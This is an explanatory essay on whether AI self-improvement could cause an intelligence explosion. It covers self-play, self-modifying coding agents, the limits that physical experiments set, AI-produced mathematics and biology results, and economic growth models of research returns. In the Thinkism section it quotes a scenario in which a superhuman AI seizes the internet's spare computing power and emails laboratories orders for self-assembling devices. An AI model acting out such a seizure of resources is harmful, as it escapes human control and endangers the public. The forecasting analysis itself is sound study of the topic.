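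In *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, Schaul (2024) argues that self-play could extend well beyond board games. He claims that an agent in a closed system, which he defines as one with no inputs or outputs, "can master any desired capability" if its feedback stays in line with what an outside observer would want, its experience stays broad enough, and it has enough computing resources.

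Schaul's example is a sealed system that tries to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers. It contains an agent, a collection of theorems and conjectures, and a program that checks proofs. The agent earns a point for each new proof that passes. It also proposes intermediate results and stores them so it can build up to harder proofs. Schaul ran no experiment, and he concedes that mathematics avoids most of the difficulty because a proof checker is so reliable. He thinks no current method of training language models provides good enough feedback for a closed system that works in ordinary language.

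Computation can give a learner with limited computing power usable information even when no new data comes in. Standard information theory holds that processing data can't add to the information in them, and the rules of chess do already determine the best move in every position. But someone who knows the rules still needs a great deal of computation to find that move. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) makes this idea precise for learners with limited computing power. One of its demonstrations applies simple rules to data repeatedly. One rule produces little information of any kind, another produces mostly randomness, and a third produces both randomness and structure that a limited learner can pick up.

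### Training on a model's own output

A language model that learns from its own text has no equivalent of the rules of chess. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) point out in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* that if a model is trained only to reproduce its predecessor's output, perfect training produces the predecessor again. The system would then reach Heylighen's fixed point in the first round.

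A model that learns imperfectly from its predecessor's output can end up worse than its predecessor. Suppose a model uses an expression in one in every thousand texts, and its successor learns from 1,000 of those texts. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the expression. The successor may then never use it, and later generations would have no way to recover it. Researchers call the build-up of such losses and distortions model collapse.

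Collapse is avoidable, however. Zenil and colleagues note that the outcome depends on whether synthetic text replaces the older data or adds to them, and on what corrects it. In their simplest model, each generation gives some weight to outside data, which removes that share of the remaining error. If the weights are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, only 1% of the original error remains after 99 generations. If they are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, about 29% of it never goes away. As with self-improvement, the test is whether the weights have a finite sum. If they don't, the error shrinks toward zero even if the model relies on outside data less and less.

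A model can still learn from text it writes for itself if something selects the useful parts. According to *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026), the useful tasks are neither too simple for the model nor so hard that they look random to it. Selecting these tasks seems to be difficult, since *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most self-improvement loops level off quickly when they run without human help.

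### Agents that rewrite their own code

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to recursive self-improvement. The system is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are rarely possible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine uses tests instead. It began with one coding agent, a language model together with software that lets it read, edit and run programs. The agent could rewrite that software, but the model's weights stayed frozen.

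In each of 80 rounds, the system picked an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The agent studied its own test records, proposed a new feature and added it to its code. The new version then took a set of programming tests and joined the archive if it could still edit code. Keeping weaker agents let the system return to ideas that proved useful only later.

On SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, the best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves better editing tools and learned to make several attempts and choose among them. When the original agent, rather than its improved descendants, made all the changes, the gains tapered off quickly. The improvements also worked with a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved 19.0% of SWE-bench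 tasks with the original software and 59.5% with the evolved version.

The test results were the outside signal. People had written the tests before the run began, and no new information about the world arrived during it. A SWE-bench run took about two weeks, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues leave open whether the gains would have continued in a longer one.

Later systems make more of the process editable or search it differently. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive all of an agent's descendants are, and Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while it works. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues let the system rewrite the procedure that proposes improvements, which the Darwin Gödel Machine kept fixed. The new system did about as well on Polyglot as the Darwin Gödel Machine, improving from 8.4%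 to 26.7%.

The more striking result came from grading answers to Olympiad mathematics problems. Systems that had already improved themselves at two very different tasks, reviewing papers and designing rewards for simulated robots, started at 0%. The untrained system also started at 0%, because it did not give its answers in the required form. After 50 rounds with the improvement procedure held fixed, the experienced systems reached 63%, while the untrained one stayed at 0%. The experienced systems had learned general ways to improve, such as keeping a record of which changes had worked.

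That advantage faded in longer runs. After 200 rounds in which the procedure could change too, the experienced systems reached 64% and the inexperienced ones 61%, which was not a statistically significant difference. Improvement seems to have levelled off, and Zhang and colleagues mention saturation at higher scores. The model, tasks and scoring method all stayed fixed, and the researchers don't claim to have shown unlimited or self-accelerating improvement.

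But levelling off on a test is weak evidence for premise 2. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) show in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* that if every round raises a score that cannot exceed 100%, the gains must shrink towards zero, because they can't add up to more than the gap between the starting score and 100%. A system would therefore level off on such a test even if its ability grew forever.

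In one experiment, coding agents revised their own attempts at 55 real software problems over four rounds. Some agents received no information about the previous attempt, while others saw the earlier code, or the code and a list of the tests it still failed. Gains from further rounds shrank towards zero, although the problems still unsolved were also harder. In 401 real programming sessions, the amount of code changed fell steadily from one saved version to the next. But it fell in the same way in 9,395 sessions from before AI tools existed. Human programmers get information from outside, so the pattern alone can't show that a lack of it causes the slowdown.

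### Whether the data centre is closed

Whether premise 2 holds depends on what the system is cut off from. Zenil and colleagues distinguish a system that runs without human labour, which could still read instruments and perform experiments, from one that is "epistemically closed". In the second kind, the same family of models supplies the training targets, the evidence and the judgement of success, with no independent check on whether any of it is correct.

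| What the system lacks | What it may still have | Must it stop improving? |
|---|---|---|
| Human labour | Instruments, databases, experiments | No |
| New information from outside | Stored data, rules, tests, proof checkers | Not until it exhausts what these can teach it |
| Any independent check | Its own output and opinions | Probably, since it can't tell improvement from change |

The premise is convincing only for the last of these. It holds for the others only in a trivial sense, because a fixed stock of chips can store only a finite number of programs, and one of them must be the best on any given measure. That limit also applies to a system with an internet connection, and it could be far above human intelligence.

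In the strict version of the scenario, the AI system in the data centre receives no new information from outside, so it is closed by the definition in premise 2. But it isn't epistemically closed, because it can run experiments whose results may contradict what it expected. For example, it can train a copy of itself by a new method and give both versions the same problems. It can also keep some human-written text out of training and measure how well each copy predicts it. The Darwin Gödel Machine worked under similar conditions, since its model and tests were fixed in advance. A sealed data centre with a copy of that model could have run the same experiment.

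More copies would not substitute well for independent checks. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues pooled 30 agents built on one family of models and found 23 of 55 problems on which most of the agents failed, so a majority vote would have got all 23 wrong.

A system cut off from the world would probably improve unevenly. It could keep setting itself harder problems in mathematics and programming, where it can check the answers, while in medicine it would have only the records it started with. A network connection would give it whatever people had measured since then, but not the results of experiments nobody had performed.

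## Which discoveries need physical experiments

Some facts aren't on any network because nobody has done the experiment that would reveal them. Kevin Kelly, founding executive editor of *Wired*, based an argument against the singularity on this point in *Thinkism*, a late 2008 essay on his blog The Technium. Thinkism is his word for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems.

Kelly was answering a scenario he attributed to believers in the singularity. In it, an AI smarter than any human takes over the internet's unused computing power, learns within hours to design artificial proteins, and emails orders for them to a dozen laboratories. The proteins arrive by courier two days later and, once mixed, assemble themselves into a tiny device that can build more advanced devices.

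Kelly objects that this confuses intelligence with work. However clever a machine is, it can't find out how cells age by reading the scientific literature and thinking about it, because the literature doesn't contain enough data. Somebody has to do the experiments, and experiments on living things take days, months or years. Even physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Kelly expects scientists to simulate whole cells at high speed one day, but they would still have to check the simulations against real cells, which can't be sped up in the same way.

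He concludes that useful AIs "have to be embodied in the world". He then mentions experiments, prototypes and failures, so a laboratory would seem to count as well as a robot's body. His conclusion is mainly about speed. He accepts that a machine smarter than people may well exist by 2045 and hopes it will make discovery significantly faster, denying only that the results will be instant. His examples come from medicine and physics. He lists making smarter machines among the problems the singularity is supposed to solve, but never asks what experiments that would take.

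In a later restatement, *The Thinkism Fallacy*, Kelly keeps the example of ageing but leaves out the collider and the remark about embodiment. He adds that intelligence is overrated in science, where imaginative or persistent people often succeed when the smartest don't. He expects people to supply these other qualities once machine intelligence is cheap. This addition supports premise 3 less well than the original argument does, because a better machine might well be more persistent or imaginative, but no improvement in AI by itself changes the speed of a cell's metabolism.

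### How far intelligence can speed up an experiment

*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, begins by questioning how much data a discovery needs. The Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to make hot-air balloons, but apparently never thought of it. Craftsmen were making lenses more than 2,000 years before anyone saw a cell through a microscope. The reply also cites a study in which half the participants recognised Napoleon from a picture of 6 by 7 pixels, or about 168 bits.

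The Napoleon example is weaker than it looks because the participants must already have known his face, so the 168 bits only had to distinguish it from other faces they remembered. The balloon is a better example because it shows that people can overlook an invention for centuries even when they have all the materials. But Kelly's point is that some of the data on ageing is missing. The best answer in *Think Twice* is that the amount of missing data depends on the goal. A treatment that repaired the damage of ageing faster than it built up might not require a full understanding of cells.

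The reply then lists ways to speed up the experiments themselves. A more intelligent experimenter could run them faster, make them smaller, run many at once, and choose the most informative ones. One automated machine, for instance, tests 1,536 chemical compounds in a single cycle, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. A researcher who chooses experiments better might learn from ten what another would need a thousand to learn.

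Loosemore points out that running experiments in parallel doesn't make any of them shorter. If each of five experiments takes six months and depends on the result of the one before, the series takes two and a half years, no matter how many other experiments run at the same time. Extra intelligence could save the most time by improving the choice of experiments, which might cut the series from five to two.

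Loosemore admits that a machine designing faster hardware might have to wait for silicon crystals to grow, but suggests that clever experiments on a tiny scale could yield the same information sooner. His main argument is that companies complain about a shortage of research staff but not about nature being too slow. He thinks it would be a strange coincidence if companies had run out of scientists just as experiments reached their maximum speed, so more intelligence should find ways to speed experiments up.

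That may be true, but experiments could still become the main source of delay once scientists were plentiful. Let f be the share of a project's time that goes on waiting for experiments, and suppose that machines do everything else s times as fast. The whole project then runs

1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

times as fast as before. If experiments take a tenth of the time and machines do the rest a thousand times as fast, the project speeds up only 9.9 times. Even instantaneous thought would give a thousandfold gain only if experiments took no more than a thousandth of the time to begin with. Loosemore suggests that an AI a thousand times as intelligent as a human might bring a thousand years of science in one year, but he assumes that experiments would not become a significant delay. Kelly's argument is that, in biology at least, they would.

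### When the object of study is a program

AI research also depends on experiments, but these run on computers, like those in the data-centre test case. A shortage of chips or electricity can delay them, but nobody has to handle samples or build instruments.

Whether this satisfies premise 3 or refutes it depends on what "physical" means. A training run takes place in the physical world, takes time, and gives a result that nobody could have found by thought alone. If that makes it a physical experiment, the premise is true of AI research and Kelly is right that thinking isn't enough. But a data centre can run such experiments by itself, so in that sense the premise gives no reason to expect robots. The premise gives a reason only if "physical" means experiments on something other than the computer, and most AI research doesn't involve those.

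Kelly's point about simulation doesn't apply to AI research in the same way. Scientists have to check a simulated cell against a real one, but when an AI system trains a copy of itself by a new method, the copy is the real thing. The experiment can still mislead researchers in two ways. A result from a small model may not hold for a large one, and a high score on a set of tests may not mean that the model is useful for anything else. A bigger computer run can settle the first doubt, but the second may take evidence from outside the computer.

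### A proof, a training method, a chip process and a drug

The need for physical experiments varies greatly from one kind of discovery to another.

| Discovery | What one test needs | How long the work takes | Can simulation replace the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A proof | A computer that runs a proof checker | Hours or days, including the search for the proof | The test is already a computation |
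| A training method | Chips, electricity and a set of problems | As long as it takes to train and test a model | The test is already a computation, though a small model may mislead |
| A chip process | Silicon, chemicals and factory equipment | As long as its slowest physical steps | Partly; someone must still make and measure a chip |
| A drug | Molecules, cells, animals and finally patients | Days for a first result, years for the whole series | Partly; only patients can show that it works in patients |

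OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the total cost of finding solutions to ten problems at roughly $2,000. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. The solution took its model about 88 hours, and writing the proof in a formal language and verifying it took another 17, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

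The time needed to test a training method depends on the size of the model. The Darwin Gödel Machine averaged roughly one round of changes every four hours, but it didn't train any models. A full training run on a large model can take much longer. More or faster chips can shorten that run, whereas researchers running a drug trial must wait for patients to respond, however much equipment they have.

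### The mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. The manuscripts form 372 families, so OpenAI does not claim to have solved 722 separate problems. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains that one family may contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs.

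OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* cites a *Scientific American* report that nearly all the results came from a single agent answering a single prompt. If the proofs are right, software made many discoveries without any physical experiment.

The strongest evidence that a proof is right is a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported on 29 November that about 42% of main results had such a version. The share can be much lower in particular fields. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts connected with his specialty in number theory. He found seven relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error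 obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day. One contained a sign error that invalidated its argument, and the other two relied on that manuscript. OpenAI also corrected 14 more. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit at OpenAI with finding the problems, while Infobae credits outside experts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

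A Lean proof shows that the conclusion follows from the formal premises, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement is the one mathematicians had in mind and judge whether it matters. OpenAI consulted an independent group of mathematicians on how to release the work, but Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) notes that the group did not endorse the proofs. Some manuscripts are also barely readable. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible.

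Poor writing is a serious fault in proofs meant to help human mathematicians, but it matters less for self-improvement. A machine could build on a proof that no person can follow, provided that the formal statement is right and the checker accepts the proof. Unchecked proofs are a greater danger to self-improvement, because one error can invalidate everything that depends on it, as happened with the three withdrawn manuscripts. The remedy in both cases is more checking, much of which a computer can do.

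### The enzyme and the people at the bench

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic published *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, announcing a biological finding from its new laboratory. CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. The new system, which Anthropic calls ART, is built around a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Earlier studies had identified the enzyme, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, but Anthropic claimed that Claude was the first to recognise an array of repeated DNA sequences beside it and an additional protein.

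Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that about 950 agents running on Claude searched a DNA database for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for this type of enzyme and picked out 20 for closer study. Anthropic's staff gave the initial instructions and did all the laboratory experiments. Nobody yet knows what the enzyme system does, and other scientists had not reviewed the results when Anthropic published them.

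Physical work therefore came before and after the search. People had collected the DNA from oceans, soil and other habitats. The agents also used raw data from a 2022 experiment that measured the RNA viruses produced inside a microbe. The agents found something new in these old measurements in less than a day, which suggests that not every discovery needs its own experiment. But the old measurements can't show everything the system does, so people have to do new lab experiments to find out the rest.

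Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputes that the discovery was Claude's. He says in The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) that he first came across these enzymes in 2022 and that his group has studied them since. The group had analysed the data from the 2022 experiment a year before Anthropic's announcement. It had not published its findings, but it had shared drafts and details with Claude while using it for writing, coding and other tasks. Mestre is concerned that Anthropic may have trained later models on this material.

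Anthropic replies that it did not train Claude on users' transcripts, that its biologists have no access to them, and that it knows of no earlier publication describing the system. Mestre accepts that he can't be sure and that coincidences happen. The materials he produced seem to show that Claude was closely involved in his research, but they don't show that the later agents had learned from it. Whether they had matters a great deal for how much Claude can discover without help, but less for premise 3, because on both accounts the search relied on measurements people had made.

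*Claude accelerates protein design* describes an Anthropic project in which people chose the targets and wrote the opening prompt, and Claude then designed proteins with minimal human involvement. Across 15 targets, more than 20% of the designs succeeded, but the success rate for individual targets ranged from 0% to 90%. These are good results given how little guidance Claude needed. Testing was still necessary, because if Claude had been able to predict which designs would fail, it could have left them out.

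The next step would be for an AI system to run the equipment as well. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, does not rule out having Claude do this eventually, with suitable safeguards. Machines like the one that tests 1,536 compounds at a time already do some of the handling. They are robots in the broad sense, but they repeat a few fixed movements and need no intelligence of their own. An AI system without a body could choose the compounds, have these machines test them, and use the results to choose the next ones. This cycle could run without human scientists, although people would probably still deliver materials and make repairs.

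Drugs would take longer even then. According to R&D World, Anthropic plans to look for treatments for neglected diseases but did not say what it would do with any promising candidates. A drug company would normally begin clinical trials at that stage, and these depend on patients and on how long their illnesses take to respond.

### Whether skill at AI research carries over

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that AI systems that can improve AI research inside a computer won't quickly become good at everything else, including biology. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Reed thinks AI systems in a sealed data centre would improve their test scores and appear to approach superintelligence, but their abilities wouldn't carry over to the outside world.

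Reed's first reason is that AI systems become good at what they can practise. For most jobs, the available text describes the work without recording the steps. Training a model on such text is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Coding is an exception because the text is the work. He doesn't think more efficient learning would solve this, since a system can't learn from data that don't exist.

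Reed doubts that simulation would help either, partly because the machines couldn't judge success at a task they didn't yet understand. His other reason is that some information doesn't exist until people respond to something new, so a simulation can't contain customers' verdict on a product that nobody has offered them. He also points out that test scores can mislead even in coding, because software maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept.

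A direct test would take two copies of one model, give only one extra training in coding and AI research, and then compare the real outcomes of their work in other fields. None of the recent cases is such a test, though some are relevant to Reed's claim.

- The mathematics manuscripts fit his argument, because a proof is text and a computer can check it.
- The enzyme search counts slightly against him, because the agents wrote their own software to explore the DNA databases, so skill at coding was useful in biology. But the team behind the search also trains Claude in biology, so the credit doesn't all belong to coding.
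- GPT-6 Astra's success at the unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games is hard to square with a strict need for practice at each task, though the games give quick feedback.
- The humanoid robot test supports Reed, since models that write excellent code were bad at handling objects.

So Reed's claim looks too strong for tasks with quick, clear feedback, but more plausible for tasks like treating an illness or running a company, where feedback is slow and success is hard to measure.

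Reed's answer on efficient learning is also incomplete. He is right that a system can't learn from nothing, but it could collect data after it left the data centre, and with better algorithms it might need only a hundredth as much real-world experience. Reed replies that researchers in a data centre couldn't tell which learning algorithm was best without a varied set of real problems to test the algorithms on. But they could compare algorithms on thousands of unfamiliar games and simulations. Nobody knows whether the algorithm that learned those fastest would also learn fastest in a hospital or a business.

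Even if Reed is right, AI systems could become far better than people at AI research while lagging behind in other fields. They would catch up by working for customers who shared their data. Robots would be one way to reach more kinds of work, but Reed expects them to come later than agents that use ordinary computers.

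## Whether better software alone can drive an intelligence explosion

A lab can test an improvement to AI software and put it to use with what is already in a data centre, which isn't true of medical research. AI systems can therefore keep improving AI software, but the process won't necessarily speed up. Each improvement gives the lab more capable AI researchers, but it also uses up one of the easier ideas, so the next improvement takes more work. Progress accelerates only if research effort grows faster than ideas get harder to find.

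### A formula for the loop

Economists already had an equation for a contest of this kind. Charles Jones proposed it in 1995 to describe the growth of technology, and Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how recent writers have adapted it to AI. Let A be the level of software, measured by how much research one unit of computing power can do, and let R be the total research effort. Leaving out a constant, software improves at the rate

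dA/dt = A^(1−β) × R^λ

The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves, and λ measures how well researchers' efforts add up. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is lower, some of them are duplicating each other's work.

With a fixed team of human researchers, R stays the same, and the percentage growth of A slows down whenever β is above zero. AI researchers change this, because the same chips can run twice as many of them once the software is twice as efficient. R then rises in proportion to A, and the equation becomes

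dA/dt = A^(1−β+λ)

Dividing by A gives a growth rate of A^(λ−β), so each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Suppose β is 1 and the first doubling takes six months.

| λ | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | Time to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.9 months | 21 months | 10 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 5.2 months | 1.7 months | 2.9 years |

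Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1. But only the difference between λ and β affects these times, so a λ of 1 with a β of 0.8 also gives the bottom row. A modest change in either exponent can determine whether the process fades or runs away, which is why much of the debate is about how to measure them.

### Why the doublings can't keep getting shorter

In the bottom row, the infinite series of doublings takes a total of 6 / (1 − 2^(−0.2)), or about 46 months, after which A would be infinite according to the formula. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen.

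One reason is that software can only get so efficient. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) very roughly estimates that efficiency could improve by 12 or 13 orders of magnitude. Twelve orders of magnitude is about 40 doublings, and under the formula the last doubling would take less than a day.

Ord's main reason is that every trip around the loop takes time. He compares the loop to the howl that builds up when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, because the sound has to cross the gap before the next increase. In AI research, each step lasts as long as it takes to build a better system and put it to work. If a step can't be shorter than some minimum time, only a finite number fit before any given date. Each step adds a finite amount, so A stays finite. Growth can still be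 faster than exponential, but only if each step multiplies A by more than the last.

Forethought estimates that training a new leading model takes about three months, although fine-tuning an existing model is much quicker. In the example with λ at 1.2, the sixth doubling takes exactly three months. To keep up with the formula after that, each new model would have to be more than twice as efficient as its predecessor. If each one only doubled efficiency, growth would become steadily exponential, but software would still become 16 times as efficient every year. Ord's argument therefore rules out the mathematical infinity but not an explosion in the ordinary sense of a very rapid rise. The delay also gives robots no role, because it is the time a computation takes to finish.

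### Estimates of the return on research

Progress accelerates when λ/β, usually written as r, is greater than 1. This ratio is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total amount of research doubles, so researchers can estimate it by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research input. If both triple every year, r is 1.

Several groups have made such estimates. Two papers come from Forethought, *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) and *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden). Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill published theirs through Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, and Ege Erdil and colleagues studied computer chess. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares all of these with a new estimate.

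| Source | Kind of software | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several kinds | None | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

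Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only one range lies entirely above it. Forethought concludes that the software loop has about a 50% chance of accelerating by itself, leaving aside human obstacles such as regulation. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use Ho and Whitfill's figures to calculate how quickly AI progress would speed up once AI did all the research. If r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

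The estimates depend on what counts as research input. Tadepalli's figure of 1.07 comes from efficiency growing about 2.5-fold a year while staff at leading labs grew about 2.4-fold. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) also counts the computing power labs use for experiments, which has roughly tripled each year. If staff and computing power each made up half of the input, Tadepalli's efficiency figure would give an r of about 0.94, and progress would fade.

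The growth of efficiency is even less certain. The estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect include both 3.5-fold and tenfold yearly improvements in the software used to build AI. Dividing the tenfold figure by the growth in staff would give an r of about 2.7. The data are so disputed that nobody can say with confidence whether the true value of r is above or below 1.

### Thorstad's objections

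In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024), the philosopher David Thorstad grants that machines may approach human intelligence but doubts that their intelligence would then keep growing at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude above ours. In one model by Bostrom, for example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad regards such claims as extraordinary and thinks that believers in an intelligence explosion haven't supported them with correspondingly strong evidence.

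He points out that rapid growth often levels off. The world's population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known 1960 model predicted that it would become infinite by 2026. But in 2019 the United Nations projected that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find in almost every field. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Computer chips are his most relevant example. Moore's law, the doubling of chip capacity about every two years, continued from 1971 to 2014 only because the industry kept spending more on research while research productivity fell 18-fold.

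The growth model already allows for falling research productivity, since a β above zero means that ideas get harder to find. The chip figures suggest that this need not rule out an intelligence explosion. Chip capacity doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. If research productivity fell 18-fold while the pace of doubling stayed the same, research effort must have grown 18-fold, or just over four doublings. Each doubling of research effort therefore produced roughly five doublings of capacity, and Forethought reports a similar figure for computing power per dollar. So r can be well above 1 even while research productivity falls steeply.

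Chip progress did not accelerate, because better chips didn't automatically produce more chip researchers, and people had to train and pay them. Better AI software does supply more research labour, so software progress could accelerate despite the same diminishing returns. That makes the analogy with chips weaker than Thorstad suggests, but it doesn't show that r for AI software is close to 5.

His demand for evidence of sustained growth is harder to answer. An r of 1.2 measured over the last decade is weak evidence of what r will be once software is a million times as efficient, and r would presumably fall as software approached its limits. Ord replies that a formula can be useful without holding forever. A formula for accelerating growth might describe AI well over a very large range before growth levels off. The population example suggests that how far growth can go matters as much as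 how fast it begins, and Forethought's estimate of 12 or 13 orders of magnitude is too uncertain to settle how far software can improve.

The growth model also describes something different from what Thorstad is attacking. If A rises a thousandfold, the same chips can do a thousand times as much research of the same kind. Ord calls this a "labour explosion", because it increases the number of AI researchers without necessarily making any of them smarter. He regards it as a lower bound, since the AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent. But nobody has a good measure of how much more intelligent those successors would be.

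### The compute objection

A lab with a million AI researchers and a fixed number of chips might find most of its researchers waiting for their turn to run an experiment. How much this matters depends on how easily thought can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. In a common formula that gives the two inputs equal weight, research output is

F = (½ K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

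where K is the computing power available for experiments and L is the number of researchers. Suppose both start at 1, and K stays there because the lab gets no new chips.

- If σ is 0.5, the formula simplifies to 2 / (1/K + 1/L). However many researchers join the lab, output never more than doubles.
- If σ is 2, it simplifies to ((√K + √L)/2)². A hundred times as many researchers then produce about 30 times as much.

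Whitfill and Wu (2025) show in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that if σ is above 1, the condition for explosive growth is λ > β, as in the simple model. If σ is below 1, software alone can produce an explosion only if β is negative, meaning that each discovery makes the next one easier to find. In that case, human researchers could have produced an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

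To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how AI companies had responded to prices. When computing power gets cheaper relative to staff, a company that can easily replace one with the other should buy much more computing power per employee. Their 27 yearly observations covered wages, staff and the price of computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They estimated σ at 2.58, which is high enough to make an explosion possible.

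They then assumed instead that experiments have to get bigger as a lab's best models do, so that progress depends on how many experiments of nearly the largest size the lab can run. With the same data, they estimated σ at −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

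Neither result is reliable, because Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing power. They took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. In the calculation about large experiments, this assumes that the number of such experiments never changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later Epoch AI estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would not distort the results if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

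The dispute is therefore about whether small experiments are informative enough. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones. AI researchers might learn to do this better, but many ideas that work in a small model may fail in a large one. More efficient software would also reduce the compute each experiment needs. Whitfill and Wu answer that it would make the best models more powerful by the same proportion, so a lab could not run any more experiments at the frontier. That answer is convincing only if experiments have to keep pace with the frontier. A lab willing to test ideas on models as capable as last year's could run more and more experiments as software improved.

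A fixed stock of chips could also limit the benefit of better algorithms in the final training run. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that algorithms have been improving faster for large models than for small ones. For the initial stage of training, the estimates are 2.5-fold a year at the frontier and 1.5-fold at small scale. In their extreme illustration, a model's capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power used to train the model. If T stops growing, better algorithms eventually make no difference. But algorithms may have improved faster for large models because labs expected to have more chips every year and looked for algorithms that would suit them. AI researchers with a fixed stock would have a reason to look for different algorithms.

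If the compute objection is right, it supports premise 4, that better machines need better hardware. But the existing chip industry could supply that hardware, so the objection doesn't directly support the claim that machines need robots.

### Tasks that only people can do

The simple model assumes that AI can do every part of the research. Tadepalli drops this assumption, partly because in the model, enough weak researchers can match any strong one. For example, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's early GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and separates progress in capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do at all) from progress in efficiency (how much of that work it can do with a given amount of computing power).

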